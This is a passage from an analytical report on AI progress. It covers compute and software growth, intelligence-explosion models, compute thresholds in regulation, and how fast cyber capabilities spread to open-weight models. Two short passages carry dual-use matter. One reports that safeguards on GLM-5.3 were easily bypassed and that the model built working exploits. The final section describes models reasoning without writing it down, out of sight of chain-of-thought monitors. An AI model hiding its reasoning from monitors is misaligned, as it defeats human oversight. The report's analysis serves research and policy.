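Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges exactly that. The argument uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt:

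software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Here progress is a rate, and labour includes both human and AI work. Doubling labour alone multiplies the rate by 2^0.55 = 1.46, doubling R&D compute alone multiplies it by 2^0.45 = 1.37, and doubling both doubles the rate. To explain an acceleration, both inputs should be measured against their old trends, since ordinary growth in staff and compute was already needed to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Many combinations can double the rate of software progress:

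| R&D compute, relative to trend | Labour, relative to trend | Labour's share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 74% |
| 2 | 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 29% |

In the second row, for example, the extra compute contributes a factor of 1.5^0.45 = 1.20 and the extra labour a factor of 2.5^0.55 = 1.66. Each input's share is the logarithm of its factor divided by the sum of the two logarithms. If all the extra labour comes from AI, the last column is AI's share.

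Tadepalli expects something like the third row. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many testable ideas, the developer has a strong incentive to double the compute for testing them. In this model, doubling compute is the most profitable response if each additional unit of compute costs the same and each additional unit of progress is worth the same. In that case, 55% of the credit for the joint gain goes to AI and 45% to compute. Multiplying these shares by METR's 80% attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to R&D compute. The remaining 20% has other causes.

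The weak point is how much R&D compute grew. Additional chips are scarce, and taking them from customers or large training runs is costly. If labour grows by a factor of K and compute by only K^x, AI's share of the joint gain is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45x). An 80% share requires x to be about 0.31, which means that compute only about doubles when labour grows tenfold. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports Tadepalli's calculation that such a small increase in compute would make sense only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Tadepalli doubts that a frontier developer would have adjusted so little after a year.

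Anthropic's spending still suggests that its adjustment may have been limited. The figures in Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, combined with Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024, imply that spending grew roughly fourfold a year both before and after that date. Extra R&D compute would therefore have had to come mainly from other uses. Research and training already used more than half of Anthropic's compute budget in 2025, so moving chips from serving customers could not have doubled their combined share. Anthropic could have moved chips from final training runs to experiments, but training compute would then have grown more slowly.

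A result between the second and third rows therefore fits the spending data better than full proportional growth does. It would attribute 55–74% of the joint gain to AI, or 44–59% of the total acceleration if METR's 80% covers both. Tadepalli makes a good case that 80% is too high for AI's direct effect, but the evidence that the true share is below half is much weaker.

The disagreement is partly about what it means for AI to cause something. Barlark reports that Tadepalli thinks METR may have credited AI with the effects of additional R&D compute, because Anthropic needed that compute only once AI had made more experiments possible. On that view, the 80% attributed to AI is a reasonable estimate of how much of the acceleration would disappear without AI's help. Estimating what would happen if R&D compute stopped growing requires Tadepalli's division instead.

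### Google DeepMind's different findings

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that month no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, which is consistent with AI writing most of the code because an engineer can direct a change without typing any of it. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor measure of the pace of research.

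One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, not to help from AI. If that is right, outsiders could mistake such a score for a sign of self-improvement. They cannot check the explanation without knowing how much additional compute went into the model.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different account a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

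The two accounts could both be true. AI might do much of the work behind each gain while the overall rate of progress stays constant, for example because further gains have become harder to find. The lab also released several Gemini 4 models in quick succession that autumn, and the later ones may have benefited more from AI than those the October finding covered. More frequent releases alone don't show faster progress, since a developer can split the same yearly improvement across more models. The October finding is better evidence of whether progress had accelerated by then, because it rests on a measured trend, while the interview contains a judgement about causes.

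### What would reconcile the results

Anthropic may have accelerated more than Google DeepMind. Their indices may also measure different things, and a test with many programming tasks would show more acceleration than one with few. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is roughly what one would expect if some had sped up and others had not, although METR's own explanations concern data quality. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to score both companies' internal models on the same benchmarks, with the same inference budget, and date each model by when its training finished.

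Epoch AI's test is compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic if people still supply the important ideas and AI mainly speeds up testing them. It is harder to reconcile with Cotra's tenfold gain in labour. If researchers spend a fifth of their time inventing methods and AI doesn't help with that part, they can work at most five times as fast, even if everything else takes no time. The smaller gains in the table, of 2 to 3.5 times, are easier to reconcile with the test. Anthropic's internal models may also have been better at invention than the ones Epoch AI tested. Repeating the test on unreleased models, with a method too new for them to know, would help check this.

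Settling the dispute between METR and Tadepalli requires several years of figures for R&D compute, counted separately from compute for final training runs and customer use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a developer allocates its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures.

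A developer could go further and estimate the exponents in Tadepalli's model by experiment. It could randomly assign research teams different AI models and compute budgets, then compare how much each team reduces the compute needed for a fixed capability. Comparing four groups (older or newer AI, with normal or double compute) would show how much each input adds alone and whether better AI helps more when compute is plentiful. The teams would need to work for months on open-ended problems, because a short task with a fixed goal would again leave out the effort of finding good ideas.

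## Projecting capability forward

To project capability, a forecaster extends the trend in each input, estimates the capability those inputs would produce, carries the uncertainty through both steps, and names the events that would break the trend. Small uncertainties in growth rates matter because growth compounds. Epoch AI's interval for the annual growth of training compute is 4-fold to 6-fold, which compounds to between 256-fold and 1,296-fold over four years. Epoch AI therefore forecasts the number of large models to 2030 with a median, a conservative and an aggressive scenario, each with its own assumptions about investment and the number of models developers train.

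Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) finds that the main trends can continue to 2030. According to the report, the most likely causes of a break in these trends are a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and AI systems taking over much of AI research. The last would speed up progress, and the others would slow it down.

### How long compute can keep growing

The compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 5 each year and new chip capacity by a factor of 2.5, so the share of a year's new capacity that one run needs doubles every year. Starting from 1%, that share would reach 100% in log 100 / log 2 = 6.6 years. It would take 9.8 years if training compute grew by a factor of 4 each year, and 5.3 years if it grew by a factor of 6.

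The true starting point is probably lower. The chips sold in 2025, more than 10 million H100-equivalents, could do about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 0.4% of that. But the trend would break well before a training run used all of this capacity, because developers also need chips to run experiments and serve users, and other companies need chips.

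Taking a larger share of the industry's chips only postpones the limit. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the world total quadruples too. With chip performance per dollar rising by a factor of 1.49 a year, spending would then have to grow 2.7-fold a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, around a sixth of the world's present economic output.

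Longer runs will also soon stop contributing to growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that training compute can then grow faster than the total supply of chips only if developers use a larger share of those chips for training. If run length and that share both stayed fixed, training compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

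### The limits to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It considered power, chip manufacturing, data and the unavoidable delays within a training run, and assumed that training compute would grow about fourfold a year. If compute grows at that rate from the level of Grok 4 in July 2025, training runs would reach that size in late 2029. If it grows fivefold a year, they would reach it in spring 2029.

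A nine-month training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 40% utilisation would take about 21 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Whether the industry can supply them depends on how fast sales grow. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, they would reach about 390 million H100-equivalents in 2029, and the run would need 5% of them. If sales grow 1.5 times a year, they would reach only about 50 million, and the run would need over 40%. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

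The run would draw about 6 gigawatts of power at the end of 2029. This estimate starts from OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, which had about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and assumes that hardware energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, the rate given in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The result is within the range of 4 to 16 gigawatts that Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast for the largest runs in 2030. No known site could power the run alone. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, so the run would need nearly six sites of that size working together.

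Larger sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI built its first Colossus cluster, which draws around 300 megawatts, in 122 days, while a gigawatt site takes about two years. Companies therefore have to commit the money earlier, before they know how well the previous generation of models will sell.

*Money.* At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the 6-gigawatt run would need about $240 billion of infrastructure, which developers could reuse for other work. The Information concludes that total investment across the industry could approach $7 trillion, citing an estimate from Nvidia's Jensen Huang of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of data-centre demand by 2030. It calls capital the main bottleneck. Epoch AI is more optimistic about financing, but its view rests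 on one fast-growing developer's near-term plans and may not hold for the whole industry. The room for growth is also shrinking. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that, by the third quarter, five of the largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on investment than their operations bring in.

### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues built a model to convert a forecast of compute into a forecast of time horizons. Its first equation, given earlier, makes the growth of the horizon equal to γ times the combined growth of training compute and software. The second explains software:

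growth of software = (λ / β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how strongly experimental compute speeds up research, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Software settles at the pace where additional compute just offsets the increasing difficulty. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Everything before the last term is constant, so halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon. A fall in compute growth from 5 to 2.5 times a year cuts the logarithmic rate by 43%, which would lengthen a horizon doubling time of 7 months to about 12.

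The model assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, so it cannot produce rapid self-improvement. Including human researchers' contribution changes the result little. If staff numbers keep growing at their past rate, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The model also assumes that γ stays constant as compute grows. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, one shared slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks, but horizons levelled off somewhat at the top of the range, which suggests that γ may fall.

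Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In this forecast, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If γ does fall, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

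Part of this forecast is already out of date. Models reached horizons of about a working week in 2026, and at one doubling every 3.6 months they would reach a month around mid-2027, before the assumed slowdown begins. The faster pace also casts doubt on the forecasting model, because horizons now double about twice as fast as the seven-month trend it used, with no known matching rise in compute growth. Developers may have increased their experimental or reinforcement learning (RL) compute faster than outsiders can see. If they haven't, something besides compute must have sped up progress, and a slowdown in compute growth would not slow horizon growth proportionally.

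A forecaster can allow for this by comparing the model with the opposite assumption, that software progress continues at a fixed rate whatever happens to compute. The table applies both to the present 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), assuming that points rise with the logarithm of effective compute:

| Growth of training compute, times a year | Software slows with compute | Software stays at 3 times a year | Software stays at 10 times a year |
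|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 3.6 (runs stop getting longer) | 11.1 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| 2.5 (growth only as fast as chip supply) | 8.0 | 10.4 | 11.5 |

Three years at the slowest compute growth would therefore bring 24 to 35 points instead of 42. Even the lowest rate, 8 points a year, is faster than the 6 points a year that non-reasoning models gained, so a compute slowdown alone would not stop progress. None of these columns accounts for AI that speeds up its own development.

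### Returns to software research

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what happens once AI can do all the work of AI research. It holds the stock of chips fixed, so further progress has to come from software. The outcome depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

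They measure software by the amount of research it makes possible, so one doubling is equivalent to twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, because the easier ideas are gone, but twice as many researchers are available to do it. Therefore

length of next doubling / length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates without any new chips. If r is below 1, it slows down. Suppose the first doubling takes a month:

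| r | Work, relative to last doubling | Time, relative to last doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.35 | About 30-fold in the first year, then slower |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4,096-fold in every year |
| 1.4 | 1.64 | 0.82 | No finite limit within 5.6 months |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 | No finite limit within 2.7 months |

The last two results are mathematical extremes, since r must fall as software approaches physical limits. The first row shows that progress could be very fast over a year even while it is slowing down.

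Estimates of r come from comparing past software progress with the growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson report a median of 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of RL and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for post-training and for capability gains that efficiency figures miss, Eth and Davidson guess that r for AI software is about 1 to 4. The inputs are crude. The vision estimate, for example, measures research effort by counting the people who published papers in the field.

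The case for an explosion depends on the starting pace of progress and the room left for improvement, as well as on r. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after full automation, developers will be able to run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would start at a much faster pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes room for another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, so progress could also continue for a long time. One argument for such room is that the human brain, by Eth and Davidson's estimate, does about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and productive adulthood, a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. This comparison leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the brain, so it is weak evidence about how much compute a developer would need to train a model from random values.

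### Why a value above 1 may not be enough

Past estimates of r may credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. If the Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with compute, much of the measured software progress would not have happened on a fixed stock of chips. Anson Ho makes this objection in Epoch AI's newsletter but also thinks the estimates assumed too little software progress, 3x a year instead of 10x. Correcting that alone would roughly double r, since log 10 is 2.1 times log 3. On balance, Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks and gives about a 15% chance to an extreme outcome, such as five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

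Better software would let more AI researchers run on a fixed stock of chips, but it would not add chips for testing their ideas. In Greenblatt's model from the previous section, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and R&D compute has an exponent of 0.45. If only labour grows with software, r has to exceed 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate, and the estimate for computer vision is below that threshold.

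Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, the threshold returns to 1. This works for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but not for those that show their value only in frontier-sized runs, because such runs stay as large as the chips allow. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, calls for direct tests because past data have not settled how well labour can replace compute.

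In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that the usual models let progress become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. In practice, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers would need to avoid repeating one another's work. This limits how many can usefully work at once, though better tools and coordination can raise the limit.

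The outcome depends on how fast that ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual condition on r still holds. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology, progress still accelerates, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't claim to know which case applies, and notes that AI researchers could also become individually smarter, which would help even if adding more of them did not. Researchers could test for the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time and measuring the group size at which additional agents stop helping.

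There is already some evidence of diminishing returns from spending more on agents. In a METR experiment described in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, agents tried to speed up NanoGPT training. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour continued to bring gains. The experiment covered only one task and one generation of agents, so it can't show whether later models will hit the same limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that progress could also slow if developers can't scale up reliable evaluation fast enough.

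### How the form of the equation changes the answer

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* replaces the single number r with a chain of effects. Better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort improves software. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three terms exceeds 1:

(software growth / research effort growth) × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained per unit of software) > 1

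The paper sets the first term at ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, because it assumes that software and research effort both grow threefold a year. The third term is 6.5, the number of ECI points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of e. Each additional ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or 15%. For comparison, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain over a period in which Claude models improved by 16 points. That comes to only 9% per point, and the reported gain is probably too high.

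This suggests that progress was not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is small. With software progress of 10 times a year and the same growth in research effort, the first term becomes 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% exceeds it. However, the third term could be overestimated, which would make the threshold too low. It comes from comparing different models, and larger models tend to be newer, so some of the 6.5 points may come from better software rather than compute. If the true figure were half as large, the threshold would double to 31%. According to the paper, the gain per point should also rise as models become better at research, so an average since early 2025 may understate the present value.

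The calculation assumes that software and training compute multiply each other at any scale. An appendix compares this with an extreme form of scale-dependence, where C is capability, A software and T training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100 and A is 50. Both equations give 5,000. If AI researchers raise A to 10,000 with the same compute, the first equation gives 1,000,000 and the second only 10,000, because in the second, raising A above T has no effect without more compute. The equations give the same result as long as A stays below T, so data from a period of rapid compute growth might not show which is more accurate.

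The second equation does not rule out rapid self-improvement, however. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected more compute every year. If compute were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, and AI systems doing the research could do the same.

Acceleration could also stop partway. If half of training compute goes to a step that AI can improve and half to one that it can't, even eliminating the compute used by the first step only doubles overall efficiency. The abilities that speed up AI research may also be mainly those used in tasks with checkable answers, so rapid progress in programming and mathematics need not bring equally rapid progress elsewhere.

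### Checking a past forecast

In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reported that the leading system's computing power was doubling every nine months and extrapolated that trend to 2030. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, the paper projected that the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power.

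The record at the time was Colossus 1, which Epoch AI lists at 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. Doubling every nine months would have brought the record to about 980,000 by November 2026. It was actually 1.5 million, about 50% higher, because it doubled every seven months. Power has also grown faster than projected. The projected growth from Colossus's 300 megawatts to 9 gigawatts by June 2030 requires doubling about every 13 months, but the power record has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024.

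The projection may prove more accurate later. If Hyperion holds the record in January 2028 with its expected 3.7 million H100-equivalents, it will be about 30% above the nine-month trend. The 50% error is small compared with the uncertainty about software, but it came from extending one well-measured quantity by less than two years.

Forecasts of capability itself have both underestimated and overestimated the pace of progress. According to Ho's newsletter, an early model by Cotra gave a median date of around 2050 for artificial general intelligence, possibly more than a decade too late because it underestimated software progress. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to an intelligence explosion, assumed faster progress than has occurred. Shimabukuro (2026) reports that, by the scenario's authors' own count in February 2026, events were moving at about 65% of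 the pace they had assumed.

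## Using the estimates in safety decisions

AI safety rules target things a regulator can see or control, such as the size of a training run, chip sales or test results. How well a rule works depends on what is making models more capable. A rule based on compute tracks capability closely when the gains come from larger clusters, but it may not cover a model that a smaller developer made by distilling a stronger one.

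### Compute thresholds and how they erode

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

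A fixed amount of compute buys more capability each year. The table starts from capabilities that now take exactly 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP and shows what they would take after two years:

| Software progress, times a year | Fall in two years | From 10²⁵ FLOP | From 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ to fall to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 100-fold | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |
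| 16 | 256-fold | 3.9 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |

The last row uses MIRI's median rate for catch-up progress. At the earlier price of about $14,000 for 10²² FLOP, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. Two years later, the same capability would cost $1.6 million if the rate is 3-fold a year, or $140,000 if it is 10-fold, which many more people could afford.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, is far more capable, with a score of 148, but falls below the threshold at about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any compute missing from that estimate, such as compute for reinforcement learning, would have to add more than 70% to put Kimi K2.5 above the threshold. Grok 4 scores about the same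 as Kimi K2.5 and used roughly 86 times as much compute, though the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the most capable models of the day should rise with frontier training compute, about fivefold a year, or it will cover more and more ordinary models. If the aim is to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold should fall at the rate of software progress, so a single number can't serve both purposes for long.

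### Gains that a training count misses

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in 2026, uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training". A count of pre-training compute would therefore be the same for both models, although GLM-5.3 is much better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

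Counting RL compute, as California's law does, closes this gap in principle, but outsiders would struggle to check the count. Beam's RL used between 0.2 and 2.2 times its pre-training compute, so its total is between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's threshold falls within that range, and only Reflection AI's own records could show whether Beam exceeds it.

Inference compute is harder to cover because users decide how much to use after training has ended. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes a test in which a model may use 100 million tokens to attack a simulated corporate network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP to process that many tokens, leaving out attention. This is a millionth of its pre-training compute, so even a thousand attempts would add only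 about 0.1% to the total if regulators counted them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

Distillation can keep a capable model below the threshold even when the rule counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. In the earlier example, training the small model took 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating text for it with the larger model took another 2 × 10²⁴. The total is less than a third of the EU's threshold. To cover such a model, a rule would have to count the larger model's training too, or apply to anything distilled from a covered model. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 took the second approach, for distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute.

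### Why keep the threshold as a first filter

A developer can calculate a training run's compute before the run starts, but can test capability only once a model exists. Compute is therefore one of the few measures available early enough for a regulator to ask for security or testing plans in advance. The calculation also takes little work and doesn't require the developer to reveal its methods.

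Compute still separates large groups of models well. Mertens and colleagues compared the efficiency of models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, and found that those at the 10th percentile would need 41 times as much compute to perform as well as those at the 90th. The amounts of compute used varied far more, with models at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. A compute threshold can therefore exempt most developers from paperwork and still cover nearly all models at the frontier, where compute explains most of the performance. Compute is a poor way to rank two models that are both near the threshold.

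Some proposals add a test of company size to a compute threshold or use one instead. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft's main duties would apply to frontier developers with revenues above $500 million. Better software doesn't make a revenue test less effective, but a new company with plenty of investors and few customers could train a frontier model and remain exempt.

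Regulators should use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, then decide which duties apply by testing the finished model at several inference budgets. They also need a way to cover models below the threshold, because distillation and post-training will keep producing models that are more capable than their training compute suggests. The European Commission can do this through its power to designate models.

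### How long before a capability spreads

Safeguards on a closed model protect people only until someone releases an equally capable model without effective ones. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes one such case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI also reports that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of earlier open-weight models.

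Estimates of how long open-weight models usually take to match closed ones differ by a factor of two or more. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified the first public closed model to match the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates the delay at six to seven months.

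The cyber estimate dates from October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index and Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. That release explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the same model matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks, a delay of about five months. So open-weight models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability.

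How far a model appears to lag also depends on the kind of cyber task. In July AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks that test one skill and almost seven months behind on long attacks, although AISI had fewer long tests. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 slightly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but scored well below it at turning flaws into attacks (54.4% to 78.0%). The scores for finding flaws would mislead a regulator worried about attacks.

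Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones.

These delays are surprisingly short if open-weight developers have much less compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need 2.1 years to catch up at software progress of 3 times a year, and one year at 10 times. Even at 60 times, the top of MIRI's range, it would need about seven months. Either the gap in compute is smaller than tenfold, or followers gain something from the leaders beyond general software progress, such as distilled outputs or knowledge of which methods work. If distillation is the main reason, closed developers could lengthen the delay by detecting and blocking people who collect outputs on a large scale, though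 this wouldn't stop followers from learning methods from published papers.

Defenders' useful preparation time starts when they get access to the closed model. Suppose a developer keeps a model internal for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent appears five months after the release. The capability took nine months to spread, but outside defenders had only five of those months to prepare.

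### Acting on chips, research or the pace of growth

*Chip export rules* depend on the claims that a country needs large numbers of advanced chips to reach or use frontier capability, and that it cannot get them elsewhere. The evidence for compute's role at the frontier supports the first claim. But the best open-weight model is Chinese and about three months behind the frontier, even though China has received only about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. This short lag doesn't prove that the rules have had no effect, because Chinese developers might have been closer with more chips.

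The effect on how widely a country can use AI is easier to defend. A developer can distil a model, but each running copy still needs chips, and so does each RL attempt. Imperfect enforcement weakens this effect too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At about $30,000 each, that would be around 100,000 H100s, with a fifth of the total computing power of the chips Huawei made in 2025.

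*Limits on R&D compute* would slow software progress directly, but only if researchers, human or AI, can't make up for having fewer experiments. With the exponents in Greenblatt's model, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for R&D compute, halving R&D compute would slow software progress by 27%. If AI then increased research labour tenfold, a regulator would have to cut R&D compute about 17-fold to keep progress at its original rate. The cut would have to be larger if labour matters more than the model assumes, so the dispute over how much R&D compute contributed to Anthropic's acceleration also concerns how well such a limit would work.

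A fixed limit on R&D compute would become less effective, as a training threshold does, if better methods let researchers test ideas with less compute. It would also be hard to enforce, because the same chips run experiments and serve customers, and generating attempts for RL looks much like answering users. Developers would first have to report how they divide their compute. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list this split as one of the figures that governments could collect in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals. They accept that compute shortages could limit how much AI accelerates R&D, but still think some speed-up is plausible.

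*Limits on the pace of capability growth* can be set without knowing which input causes the gains. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require such limits and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These limits would work only if tests can measure the relevant capabilities in time and developers can slow their growth once told to.

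Measurement is the weaker of the two. If a regulator halved the present pace of 14 ECI points a year, developers could gain 1.75 points a quarter, which is less than the three to five points of uncertainty in many individual scores. A breach would become clear only after about a year, when a developer still improving at the present pace would be seven points over the limit. A general index could also miss a sharp rise in one dangerous skill. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises a related objection to another proposed framework, which is that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control and several weapons-related capabilities. Under that framework, the companies being tested would help to develop those methods.

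Timing is another problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that period. The limits would also have to apply to models that companies use only internally, since those could be the first to speed up AI research.

### Pre-training and unwritten reasoning

The source of a gain also affects how well people can supervise a model. Developers check a reasoning model's written steps for deception or dangerous plans, but a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pre-training. So if two models have equal scores, but one owes more of its ability to pre-training and the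 other to long written reasoning, monitors will probably miss more in the first. A developer that shifts compute back towards pre-training should test for unwritten reasoning again before relying on the same monitor.
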